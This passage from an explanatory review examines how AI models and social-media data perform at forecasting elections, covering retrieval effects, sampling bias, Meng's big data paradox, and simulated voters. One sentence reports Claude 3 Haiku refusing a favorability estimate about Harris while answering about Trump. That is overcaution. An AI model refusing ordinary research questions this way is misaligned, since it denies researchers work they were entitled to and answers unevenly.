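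Hindcast might have found a smaller gain, or none, if it had kept the natural mix of outcomes. The two studies also use different models and sources, so the mix of outcomes may not fully explain why their results differ.

Results also differ on politics, the category closest to elections. Hindcast's models got a few more political questions wrong after reading, while reading made almost no difference to the average in Karkar and Chopra's test. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found that news improved forecasts on average, and helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment. They tested a random sample of 100 events from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Only 7% of the events in the full set were political, so the political result probably rests on about seven events. None of these three studies has enough election questions to show whether reading helps or harms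 an election forecast.

### Stronger models

Hindcast's models were small, and Ye and colleagues deliberately chose ones older than the questions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, on 1,417 questions that date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. All four could search a frozen collection of web pages. Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.131.

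The researchers then asked expert human forecasters to examine 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts. About half were its worst-scoring forecasts, and the rest were those where it trailed the researchers' own, more accurate system by the most. The experts found significant errors of judgment in 24 and thought most of the 130 were high quality. A common error was misjudging whether political or business leaders would do what they had said.

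One such question asked whether the union of Nigerian university staff, which had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October 2025, would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and the end of the year. Opus 4.6 put the probability at 72% in one run and 75% in another. It relied mainly on the union president's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back".

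At the same press conference, he had said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. Liptay and colleagues took this to mean that the decision was still open. Their more accurate system gave a 30% probability, because the two sides had made progress on five of seven demands and the union usually gave the government some weeks to respond after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended the strike on 22 October, and in December it signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise.

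This mistake is harder to avoid than the one about hit songs. The quotation was genuine and came from the person in charge, so checking the source would not have exposed the problem. But a union leader has reason to sound determined during a negotiation whether or not a strike will follow, just as a candidate has reason to predict victory whatever the likely result.

Such errors seem to be fairly rare in strong models. The 24 cases came from the tenth of the questions where the researchers most expected to find them, and not all involved taking someone's words too seriously. In some, Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and kept relying on a base rate after the process behind it had changed. The experts did not examine the other nine-tenths, where similarly flawed reasoning may have led to correct answers by luck.

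Liptay and colleagues let all their agents search, so their test does not measure what reading adds. Other results suggest that strong systems benefit a great deal. According to a review by Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, removing search from the system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) made its Brier score 3.6 times worse on live questions. The way a model searches matters too, since Opus 4.6 scored better when it did its own research (0.131) than when it worked from summaries the researchers had given it (0.153).

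A model's own explanation is a poor guide to whether the text it read helped. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes agents that traded shares with news about the companies, with no news, and with news about other companies relabeled with the right companies' names. The agents did no worse with no news or with mislabeled news, although they had given news as the reason for 29% of their decisions when the news was about the right companies. Share prices already reflect most public news, so a trading agent has less to gain from reading than a forecaster does. A test with mislabeled news would still be useful in forecasting studies, because it separates the effect of what articles report from the effect of having articles to read.

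### Search providers and access to X

If some kinds of text mislead forecasters more than others, bots that search in different ways might get different scores. Metaculus has compared such bots in several tournaments. In early 2025, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus found that bots using AskNews, a news search service, seemed to do better than bots using its rivals Exa and Perplexity, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Metaculus later compared search providers over three seasons in 2025, and a different one came out ahead each season.

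In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search arrangements. It scored each bot against the others, with zero as the average. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.47 (95% confidence interval −2.04 to 8.99), and the AskNews bot averaged 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). Seven of the other ten bots, including the one that did no research, had intervals that overlapped with that of AskNews, so this test could not clearly separate a forecaster that read the news from one that read nothing. Overlapping intervals are a crude test, however, and a question-by-question comparison might have found a difference.

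The number of sources may matter more than the choice of provider. In the autumn 2025 tournament, bots that used more research sources tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42 across 39 bots. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers again in spring 2026, the correlation was only 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. The same survey linked higher scores to extracting text directly from web pages (0.33) and to using OpenAI's web search (0.27), but neither link was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features.

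These comparisons do not show whether chatter misleads forecasters, because Metaculus compared whole search services, and each service returns its own mixture of reporting, opinion and discussion. A useful test would keep the model and the question fixed and change only the kind of text the model reads.

There appears to be no published test of this kind for X (formerly Twitter). The bot that came 11th in the spring 2026 tournament used AskNews and the built-in search of Grok, an xAI model that can look up posts on X. Metaculus did not test the bot without Grok, so we can't tell from the bot's rank whether posts from X helped.

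The closest evidence comes from cryptocurrency trading. *PulseReddit* (2025) compared trading agents with and without a feed of Reddit posts. In rising markets, the agents lost 5.23% without the feed and 4.25% with it. The improvement was small but also appeared in falling markets. Cryptocurrency is an unusual case, though, because online enthusiasm can raise a price more directly than it can add votes for a candidate.

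### What reduces the fault

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to start from the base rate. Lu and Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B a prompt that stressed base rates and told it to discount speculative coverage. They also tightened the article filter to keep fewer articles, only the most relevant. The model's Brier score with retrieval improved from 0.250 to 0.184, but this was still worse than the 0.159 it scored with no articles. Because they changed the prompt and the filter together, it is unclear which change helped. In another version, the model made a separate forecast from each article, and the median forecast scored 0.222.

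Hindcast shows the limits of instructions like these. The model was instructed to choose a starting probability before considering the Reddit evidence, and to change it only if the evidence clearly favoured one side. The models still went wrong on the Billboard questions, possibly because the evidence report was in the same prompt, so they had already read the hype when they chose a starting probability. A stricter design would ask for the starting probability before any search.

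Evidence from tournaments is also mixed. Among the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025, those whose makers reported calculating base rates carefully tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. In the spring 2026 survey, which covered winners and non-winners, the correlation was 0.02.

Instructions to favour the base rate can also go too far, as Opus 4.6's opposite errors show. Liptay and colleagues' more accurate system gave more prominence to how its forecast might be wrong. This was one of the three most prominent elements in 38% of its explanations, against 10% for Opus 4.6. The difference may partly explain the system's better score of 0.119, but the system also averaged several runs and corrected its calibration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect.

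Taking the starting probability from outside the model may be more reliable. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested this with GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call, in which executives discuss the company's results. They varied what the model could read and how they presented the market price.

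| What GPT-5.1 received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.264 |
| News | 0.237 |
| Transcript of the previous call | 0.204 |
| Transcript and news | 0.199 |
| Transcript, news and market price | 0.167 |
| The same, with instructions to treat the price as a starting point and update it | 0.147 |

Giving the model the transcript of the previous call helped more than giving it up to 100 news items, probably because the transcript shows directly which words the company's executives use. Telling the model to start from the market price also helped, but its forecasts were still worse than the price alone, which scored 0.140. When the price was 70% or higher and the model disagreed about which outcome was more likely, the price was closer to the truth in 13 of 14 cases.

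Kim and colleagues therefore limited how far the model could move the forecast:

final forecast = 0.7 × market price + 0.3 × model's forecast

If the market price is 45% and the model's forecast is 80%, the final forecast is 55.5%. This method scored 0.139, very slightly better than the market. Models may need such a limit because they react strongly to new articles. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests, LLMs changed their forecasts more when they read opposing news, while expert forecasters tend to make small, frequent changes.

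For an election, the natural starting point would be a polling average or a market price that already reflects the polls. Starting there would protect the forecast from online enthusiasm, but the forecaster would then depend on polls, as the volume method did in 2009.

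## Who posts: sampling bias in social-media forecasts

Polls make a good starting point for other forecasts because pollsters choose whom they ask, whereas social-media users decide whether to post. If one candidate's supporters post more readily than the other's, a count of posts will favour that candidate, even if every post is sincere and the forecaster reads each one correctly.

Suppose that 48% of a country's 10 million voters back candidate A and 52% back candidate B. During the campaign, 10% of A's voters post once about the election, but only 5% of B's voters do. A therefore gets 480,000 posts to B's 260,000, or about 65% of the total, despite losing the election. In a random sample of 1,000 of these posts, about 65% would favor A, give or take 3 points. In a sample of 100,000, the share would still be about 65%, but the margin of error would shrink to 0.3 points, making the wrong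 estimate look more precise.

### How voters drop out of the data

Before a voter's opinion can reach a researcher, the voter must have an account and use it to post about politics. How much the opinion then counts depends on how often the voter posts and on which posts the platform's interface returns. At each of these stages, the rate for A's supporters may differ from the rate for B's, and the ratios between them multiply:

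odds of A in the data = odds of A among voters × ratio for accounts × ratio for political posting × ratio for posts per person × ratio for collection

Suppose 48% of voters support candidate A and 52% support candidate B, but A's supporters are twice as likely to post. The odds for A are 48 to 52 (0.92) among voters but 96 to 52 (1.85) among people who post, which gives A a 65% share. If A's supporters also wrote 1.5 times as many posts each, the odds across all posts would be 2.77 and A's share would be 73%.

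Most voters are missing from social-media samples because they do not use the platform being studied. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) lists YouTube and Facebook as the most widely used platforms, but election researchers mostly study smaller ones. Pew's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 84% of adults said they ever used YouTube and 71% Facebook, compared with 26% for Reddit, 21% for X, 4% for Bluesky and 3% for Truth Social. The Dallas Express reported that X was the only platform in the survey to have lost users since 2021, when its figure was 23%. These figures overstate how many people post, because "ever use" includes people who only read.

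People with accounts also differ from people without them. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (Yang, Hui and Menczer, 2020) cites a nationally representative British study in which Twitter and Facebook users were younger, better educated, more liberal and more attentive to politics than other people.

Among social media users, strong partisans post the most about politics. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) compares 2020 and 2024 answers from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. On both Facebook and X, people who felt warmer towards their own party and colder towards the other posted about politics more often. Political posting fell in every group between the two elections, but the gap between strong and weak partisans widened, especially on X.

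In the same data, using Twitter and posting about politics there were both associated with Democratic sympathies in 2020. Elon Musk bought the platform, now X, in October 2022, and by 2024 both were associated with Republican sympathies. X's users as a whole had become more evenly balanced, but those who still posted were disproportionately the most polarized Republicans. Musk's purchase is an obvious explanation, but comparing two election years cannot separate its effect from those of other events in between. The direction of the change matters more to a forecaster than its cause, because a correction fitted to Twitter in 2020 could have made a forecast from X worse in 2024.

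### How the choice of sample changes the electorate

Yang, Hui and Menczer studied the effect of posting frequency using about 60 million tweets on the 2018 US midterm elections, from 3.5 million accounts. They drew one group of accounts by picking tweets at random and taking the accounts that posted them, so an account with 200 tweets was 200 times as likely to be picked as an account with one. They drew another group by picking accounts at random. More than 65% of the accounts in the first group had posted over a hundred political tweets, compared with at most 12% in the other groups.

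The researchers also wanted a group of people who had definitely voted. Many Americans posted the hashtag "#ivoted" on election day, but anyone can type it, so the researchers kept only tweets with a photograph showing that a real person had just voted, usually someone wearing an "I Voted" sticker. One of them spent about 30 hours looking through 13,084 pictures and found 8,092 voters.

The three groups differed in political leaning, judging by the hashtags they used and the news sites they linked to. Self-identified voters leaned left, and randomly chosen accounts were spread fairly evenly. People whose tweets were chosen at random split into two camps, with the larger one on the right. The tone of the tweets was about the same in every group, so a researcher looking only at sentiment would have missed the difference.

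Yang and colleagues did not compare the groups with the election result, so their study shows that the findings depend on the sampling, but not which sample is most accurate. The voters with photographs also chose to show themselves, which the researchers acknowledge may favour certain ages and people who care less about privacy.

The platform's interface further limits the sample. For the 2016 presidential election, Anuta, Churchin and Luo (*Election Bias*, 2017) started from a published list of ID numbers for hundreds of millions of tweets and fetched as many as Twitter's interface allowed in the time they had. After they sorted the users by location, they had about 3 million tweets from 750,000 users.

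The sample also depends on when researchers collect the discussion, because accounts disappear. When Yang and colleagues checked the accounts in their study two months after the 2018 vote, the randomly chosen group had the largest share of inaccessible accounts, mostly because Twitter had suspended them. Nearly all the self-identified voters' accounts were still accessible.

### Why a larger sample does not help

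The standard precedent is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The American magazine had run the country's best-known election poll before George Gallup's, as Reason's *Why Polls Don't Work* recounts. It polled its own readers, along with registered car owners and people in telephone directories, and received more than two million replies, which pointed to a landslide for the Republican, Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. Americans who had a telephone or a car during the Depression were richer than the average voter, and readers who disliked Roosevelt may have been keener to reply.

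Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much such a sample is worth. For any sample, random or not,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ measures how much opinion varies (about 0.5 in a close two-way race), and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between backing a candidate and being in the sample. The equation is pure algebra and assumes only that the answers in the sample are true.

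Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, it would typically be about 0.00008. When people choose for themselves whether to take part, nothing keeps ρ that small, and Meng shows that even a slight correlation destroys most of the value of a large sample. In a close race, the number of random respondents that would give an equally accurate answer is about

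4 × (f / Δ)²

where Δ is the difference between the share of a candidate's supporters who take part and the share of everyone else who does. In the example of candidates A and B, 7.4% of voters post and Δ is 5 points, so the 740,000 posts are worth about nine randomly chosen voters.

Meng applied this to the 2016 presidential election. Using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, he estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for Trump voters. He then assumed that all the pre-election polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, about 0.95% of Trump's supporters and about 1.05% of everyone else would have answered, a difference (Δ) of a tenth of a percentage point. By the formula, these polls would be as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. Their margin of error would be 5 points, compared with 0.06 for a random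 sample of 2.3 million.

Meng's calculation shows how little a huge sample helps without a correction, which he calls the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." It does not measure how good the published polls were, because the 1% is his own rough guess and his ρ describes the raw answers before any weighting.

### Twitter's lean in 2008, 2016 and 2024

Gayo-Avello tried to forecast the 2008 presidential election state by state, using tweets that named the candidates and came from counties in seven states, two of them party strongholds and five closely contested. The number of users in each state closely matched its population, with a correlation of 0.99, but his forecast had Barack Obama winning all seven states, including Texas, which John McCain won easily. The forecast's mean absolute error was 13.1 points, compared with 5.9 for assuming that each state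 would repeat its 2004 result.

A sample that matches state populations contains enough Texans, but they may not be typical Texans. Of the roughly 2,000 users who declared their vote on Twitter, 86.6% had chosen Obama. The word-list classifier hid part of this lean towards Obama because it made many errors in McCain's favour.

Eight years later, the error was in the opposite direction. Anuta and colleagues assigned each user to the candidate they tweeted about more positively, which gave Donald Trump 52.4% of the two-candidate vote. He received 49.0%, so the estimate was 3.4 points too high. The last national polls from eight news organizations missed his share by an average of 1.4 points.

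The errors in individual states suggest that the choice of users was not the only source of error. Twitter-based estimates overstated Trump's support by 14 points in California and 7.8 in New York, which he lost heavily, but understated it by 5.3 points in Tennessee, which he won heavily. A classifier that often guesses wrong produces this pattern, because random mistakes pull every state towards an even split. Some of the error in California probably came from misclassified tweets.

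*Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024) treats polls on the platform as a more direct measure of opinion than the text of tweets, since nobody has to guess whom a respondent prefers. But respondents still choose whether to take part. In August 2024, Musk asked X's users to choose between Trump and Kamala Harris, and 73% of nearly 5.85 million votes went to Trump. Jones (2024), in *Meng’s Big Data Paradox and the Recent Twitter Poll*, discusses this result in terms of Meng's formula. In November, Trump won about 51% of the votes cast for the two candidates, so the poll overstated his share by 22 points, about the typical error of a random sample of five people.

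### Weighting users by age, sex and place

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the groups it underrepresents. Each person's weight is their group's share of the electorate divided by its share of the sample. To do this with Twitter, a researcher has to infer users' age and sex, because profiles do not list them. Gayo-Avello searched public records for users' names and counties, found the ages of about 2,500 of his 20,000 users, and reported the share in each age group.

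| Age | Share of users (%) | Share of voters in 2008 (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 23.7 | 18 | 0.76 |
| 30–44 | 54.5 | 29 | 0.53 |
| 45 and over | 21.8 | 53 | 2.43 |

About 550 users aged 45 or over therefore have to represent more than half of the electorate. When Gayo-Avello weighted users by their age group's turnout, the mean absolute error fell from 13.1 to 11.6 points. He considered this a significant improvement, but the error was still about twice that of predicting a repeat of the previous result.

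Weighting can also increase error. Meng shows that the more the weights vary, the more they magnify the effect of any remaining correlation between people's opinions and whether they take part. With the weights in the table, the error would grow by about a quarter if the correlation stayed the same, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation by more than about a fifth.

Other attempts have done no better. Tjong Kim Sang and Bos used opinion poll data to correct their forecast of the 2011 Dutch Senate election for political leaning. Gayo-Avello calculated that the corrected forecast missed by 2 points, more than twice the error of the plain tweet count.

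*Why polls fail to predict elections* (Zhou, Serafino and colleagues, 2021) reports that weighting typically removes 30% to 60% of the error from an unbalanced survey sample. Even a 60% reduction would lower the forecast for candidate A only from 65% to 55%, so the forecast would still be wrong about the winner.

### Why weights cannot correct for silence

Weighting by age assumes that within each age group, people who post have the same opinions as people who do not. Suppose candidate A has 48% support among both younger and older voters, and A's voters in both groups are twice as likely to post as other voters. Then about 65% of the posts from each group support A, and weighting by age still gives 65%. The same happens with sex, place or any other trait that does not explain why A's voters post more.

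In this example, each post for A should count as 10 voters, because one in ten of A's voters posted, and each post for B should count as 20. These weights give the true totals of 4.8 million and 5.2 million. But the researcher can't work out what share of each side posted without knowing how many supporters each side has, which is what the forecast is meant to find out.

Analyzing the posts cannot reveal ρ because, as Meng points out, everyone in a sample has taken part, so the sample contains no direct information about how taking part relates to opinion. Researchers can calculate ρ only after the votes are in. Meng suggests using its value from one election as a guide for the next. That is reasonable for surveys that use the same method each time, but Twitter's lean reversed between 2008 and 2016, and the lean among users who posted about politics reversed again between 2020 and 2024.

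People also stay silent for reasons that age and sex barely capture. If the strongest partisans post most, lukewarm supporters of both parties are missing, and weighting by party would only count the committed supporters of the underrepresented party more heavily. Polls have a milder form of the same problem. Zhou and colleagues put the response rate for American telephone polls at about 6%, and the people who answer may differ from those who do not. But pollsters decide whom to call, so enthusiastic supporters can't add themselves to the list.

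### Following users over time: Argentina in 2019

Despite these problems, Zhou and colleagues claim that tweets predicted Argentina's 2019 presidential election better than the polls did. Before the compulsory primary on 11 August, five leading pollsters on average gave Alberto Fernández only a small lead over President Mauricio Macri. Fernández won by 16 points, and the Argentine stock market collapsed. He won the general election on 27 October by 48.2% to 40.3%.

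The researchers collected tweets from 1 March onwards that named the candidates. They manually sorted the most common hashtags by the side they supported, then trained a classifier on about 228,000 tweets containing those hashtags. It correctly classified 83% of tweets it had not seen. Finally, they assigned each user to the side favoured by most of that user's tweets since March.

This method counts each account once, however much it posts, so hyperactive users get no extra weight. The long period also includes people who post rarely. When the researchers used only the last 14 days of tweets, the forecast swung widely and roughly followed the polls. But people joined the sample whenever they first mentioned a candidate, so changes in the totals could come from newcomers as well as from people changing their minds.

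Some users had tweeted equally for both sides ("undecided"), and others had written nothing that the classifier could place ("unclassified"). Three versions of the model differed in how they treated these users. In the table, "contacts" are accounts linked to a user by retweets.

| Model | Treatment of unclear users | Fernández (%) | Macri (%) | Others (%) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
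| 1 | All go to "others" | 45.9 | 32.5 | 21.6 | 6.71 |
| 2 | Undecided users join the side most of their contacts support | 49.1 | 34.0 | 16.8 | 4.21 |
| 3 | Undecided and unclassified users both do so | 48.9 | 39.6 | 11.5 | 0.53 |

The claim to beat the polls rests mainly on Model 3, which the researchers identified as the best of the three models by comparing them with the election result. The paper appeared after the election, so this is a backtest. Someone choosing among the models before the vote could not have known whether the error would be half a point or almost seven. Zhou and colleagues also average five versions, which gives an error of about 2.3 points, ordinary for a poll.

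Model 3 is more accurate than Model 2 almost entirely because it counts unclassified users as Macri supporters instead of "others". Their own tweets gave no sign that they supported him, so the model's accuracy depends on the assumption that people vote like the accounts they are connected to by retweets.

Zhou and colleagues say that they reweight Twitter users to match the census, but their results table includes no census-weighted model. The official vote shares they print add up to 108% because they give the other candidates 19.48% instead of 11.48%. This looks like a misprint, since the correct figure gives errors close to those in the table. They report 110 million tweets, but their average of about 283,000 a day over eight months comes to roughly 68 million. One of the researchers, Hernán Makse, discloses that he owns shares in Kcore Analytics.

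The primary is better evidence for the method, because even a simple count of each user's tweets since March showed the wide gap that pollsters missed. Model 3 put that gap at almost 18 points. But the primary and the general election had the same two main candidates, and voting is compulsory in Argentina, so the researchers did not have to predict who would turn out. Their earlier 14-day measure closely tracked American polls in 2016 but, by their own account, failed to predict that election. For a proper test, they would need to choose one model and publish its forecast before the vote, preferably in a country where voting is voluntary.

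## How well language models estimate opinion and votes

Language models learn from text on the web, whose writers differ from the people who vote. But a model does not count posts, so a political lean in its training text need not carry over to its answers. Much depends on whether a forecaster asks it what voters think of a candidate, who will win, how a person of a given age, sex and region will vote, or which candidate it would choose itself. A model whose own choices lean left could still estimate a right-leaning electorate correctly, just as a left-wing pollster can run an accurate poll.

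### Reporting bias and the authors of the web

Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, illustrate the effect of training text with the unfinished sentence "In the 2020 US presidential elections, I voted for". A model will probably complete it with the Democratic or the Republican candidate, and the chance of each depends on the training text, the model's settings and the rest of the prompt.

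Training text contains what people chose to write down, and they write more about some things than others. A plane crash produces thousands of articles, while a safe landing produces none. Researchers use the term reporting bias for this gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. For two kinds of event,

odds in the text = odds in the world × (texts per event of the first kind / texts per event of the second kind)

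Suppose half of a country's adults vote, and people write five times as many texts about each voter as about each nonvoter. About 83% of the texts will then describe voters, even if the writers are a perfect cross-section of the public. Reporting bias can therefore distort an estimate that has no sampling bias.

The people who write the models' training text are not a cross-section of the public. According to von der Heyde and colleagues, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned mostly from a few sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and two collections of books. Wikipedia's figures for 2023 show that 84% of the editors of its English edition were men and that the United States had the most editors of any country, 20% of the total. More than half of all web content was in English and less than 5% in German. Since GPT-3, developers of most leading models have published little about their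 training text, so outsiders can't easily tell how much this mixture has changed.

A model can partly make up for a shortage of one group's writing. If the prompt contains "I am a Republican", the model continues with the kind of thing Republicans write, even if Democrats wrote most of the training text. Describing a voter in the prompt therefore works much like weighting a poll, and it relies on a similar assumption, that the people in each group who write think like those who don't.

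### Harris and Trump in the 2024 campaign

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata used part of this data to test whether models can stand in for polls. One prompt asked each model to predict, in percentages, how voters would answer an exit poll question after the election: "Is your opinion of Kamala Harris favorable, or unfavorable?" The model could assign voters to a third category, "omit". Another prompt asked the same about Donald Trump.

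The researchers averaged each model's answers over the campaign and compared them with five polls drawn at random from an archive. All nine model configurations in the comparison overstated Harris's favorability, by 10 to 40 percentage points. The median estimate was about 60%, while the polls showed the public almost evenly split. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o put it well above 80%. The two closest to the polls were GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, and a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with web access.

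The errors on Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll.

| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Method | Models' estimates for Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | 26–28 July | Adults | Web | Too high |
| ABC News/Ipsos | 23–27 August | Adults | Web | Too high, by about 10 to 15 points |
| Quinnipiac | 23–27 August | Likely voters | Phone | Too low, typically by 5 to 8 points |
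| Gallup | 16–28 September | Adults | Phone | Too low, typically by 5 to 8 points |
| CNN | 20–23 October | Registered voters | Phone and web | Too high |

ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac polled on the same five days. If the models' estimates of Trump's favorability were well above one poll and well below the other, the two polls must have differed by something like 15 points. The models' errors on Trump are therefore about as large as the disagreement between pollsters, so they are weak evidence of whether the models lean for or against him. The models overstated Harris's favorability whichever poll they were compared with, so disagreement between polls can't explain that result.

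The polls and the prompts did not match exactly. Three of the polls surveyed all adults, while the prompts asked about voters. The polls also let people say they had not heard enough about a candidate, an option the prompts lacked. If leaving it out had raised the models' favorable figures, it should have raised their unfavorable figures too, but the models understated how many people viewed Harris unfavorably.

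Models that could search the web changed their answers more often but still overstated Harris's favorability. Other models changed their answers very little. Many repeated the same figures for days, and GPT-4o gave the same estimate for Trump throughout the campaign, so its estimate could not have reflected any shift in opinion.

Some single answers were much better than the averages. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would view Harris favorably and 51% unfavorably, with the explanation that this assumed a slight improvement on her current polls. At least one model therefore had access to the information that her ratings were weak.

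The researchers excluded some models that gave no usable figures. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer about Harris, on the grounds that it should not influence political outcomes, but answered about Trump. Parikh and colleagues point out that the remaining models may be those most willing to give confident numbers, which could make the average error larger than it would be across all models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the error may differ in current ones.

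### Asking who will win

Favorability is an opinion, and a candidate can win without being liked. A model asked who will win also draws on different text, such as polling averages, market prices and pundits' forecasts.

Many chatbots would not predict the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, so researchers inferred an answer indirectly. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that they used exit poll questions to work out which candidate's voters a model treated as "more representative of all voters". To see how such an inference can work, suppose a model estimates that 60% of Harris voters, 40% of Trump voters and 55% of all voters name a certain issue as their priority. If h is Harris's share of the vote, then 60h + 40(1 − h) = 55, so h is 0.75, and the model's estimates imply a Harris landslide.

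Small errors have a large effect on this calculation. If the figure for all voters were 50% instead of 55%, Harris's implied share would fall from 75% to 50%. Kulp also reports that models' answers changed when the user mentioned being a Democrat or Hispanic, so two people could get different forecasts from the same model.

Chatbots' predictions of who will win an election can depend heavily on polls. In an informal test before the 2026 midterms, Wheeler (2026, *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*) had ten chatbots read the polls, the betting markets and his own forecasting model, then predict the results. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*).

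The ten correct predictions are little stronger evidence than one correct forecast because, as Wheeler noted, the chatbots all relied on the same few websites. The test still suggests that much of their accuracy came from polls of real people, and that their training text was a poor substitute for them.

### Simulated voters

To create synthetic respondents, a researcher usually takes descriptions of real people from an existing survey and asks a model how each would vote.

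Von der Heyde and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to estimate votes in the 2017 German election. They described 1,905 respondents from a national election survey to the model, in German, using 13 characteristics that included age, income, religiosity, party identification and views on immigration. They collected five answers per person, and only 46% matched the votes people had reported. The model gave too many votes to the Greens and the Left, and too few to the Free Democrats and the far-right AfD. Its shares for the two largest parties were about right.

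A conventional statistical model using the same characteristics did better than GPT-3.5, especially for AfD and Free Democrat voters. The comparison favors the statistical model because the researchers had fitted it to the survey answers it was predicting. But the election took place well before GPT-3.5's training text ended, which should have helped the language model.

The model's errors suggest that it relied heavily on which party a person identified with. This worked for committed partisans, but only half of those who voted for the AfD or the Free Democrats identified with the party they chose. The model also treated East Germans as more likely to vote for the Left or the AfD, and women as more likely to vote for the Greens or the Left. In the survey, these differences were not significant after controlling for the other characteristics. Reporting bias could produce such errors, since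 commentators often write about each party's typical supporters and seldom about the many voters who don't fit the type.

The same team then tried to predict the June 2024 European Parliament election before it happened. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) gave GPT-4-Turbo descriptions of people from all 27 member states and concluded that the prediction largely failed. In a talk of the same title, von der Heyde (2025) reported that the model's predictions for 26,047 people implied an average turnout of 83%, when the actual figure was 49%. The model picked the winning party in 11 of 27 countries and missed party shares by 7 to 15 points on average.

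The errors were larger in Eastern Europe and for parties outside the green and left camps. They were also larger when the researchers gave the model only people's demographics, without attitudes such as where they placed themselves between left and right. English prompts gave more accurate party shares than local-language prompts for Germany and Sweden, but slightly less accurate ones for France and Poland. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, overstated turnout even more, though its errors on party shares were somewhat smaller.

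Part of the error may come from the survey, which was a year old by the time of the vote. The form of the question probably mattered too, because the prompt asked for the best possible prediction, either a party's name or "No" for not voting. If a person has a 60% chance of voting, the best single guess is that she votes. A model that makes this guess for a thousand such people predicts 100% turnout. Reporting bias would also raise predicted turnout if people write more about voting than about staying home, and the study can't separate this effect from the effect of the question's form.

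Using a model's single best guess for each person also distorts the differences between groups. Suppose 60% of graduates and 45% of other voters support a candidate. If the model gives each person the most likely answer for their group, its figures are 100% and 0%, and the 15-point gap becomes 100 points. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, found errors of this kind, with synthetic respondents tending to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. The election newsletter Silver Bulletin, summarizing academic work in April 2026, reported the opposite problem, that differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans were too small. Both can be true of different methods, because a model that ignores most of a person's description will make groups too similar, while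 one that turns each description into a stereotype will make them too different.

### The Czech election and the problem of memory

A 2026 study of the 2021 Czech election avoids the problem with single guesses. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda and colleagues asked four OpenAI models for two things about each of 3,880 survey respondents: the probability that the person voted, and the probability of each party if they did. They then added up fractions of votes:

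party's share = sum of P(voted) × P(party if voted) over all respondents / the same sum for all parties

Each respondent's description contained only ten facts, such as age, education, region and interest in politics, with nothing about party or ideology. A respondent with a 60% chance of voting and a 50% chance of choosing a party adds 0.3 votes to that party. The best models missed the official vote shares by about 2.5 points on average, and the GPT-4o models were in the range of late polls.

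This result is much better than the one for the European election, but the models' training text ran to October 2023 or June 2024, long after the Czech vote. GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points when asked for the result directly. A model that has memorized the result may adjust its simulated voters to match, so the 2.5-point error may not reflect any ability to predict votes from social background. A cutoff date on a search tool cannot prevent this kind of temporal leakage.

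Neruda and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation isn't always more accurate than asking the model directly, and they present it as a way to study what models have learned, not as a forecasting method. They argue that it adds structure by showing which parties appeal to the same voters. In GPT-4o's answers, people likely to vote for one of the two main opposition coalitions were also likely to vote for the other (a correlation of 0.76) and unlikely to vote for the governing party, ANO. A separate survey that followed the same voters through the campaign found a similar pattern in how they moved between parties. But journalists and academics wrote about these blocs at length before and after the election, so the models could have learned the pattern from the same text that reported the result.

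Adding up thousands of a language model's answers does not cancel errors in the same direction, such as underestimating conservative voters in every region. The word lists in early Twitter studies had the same problem.

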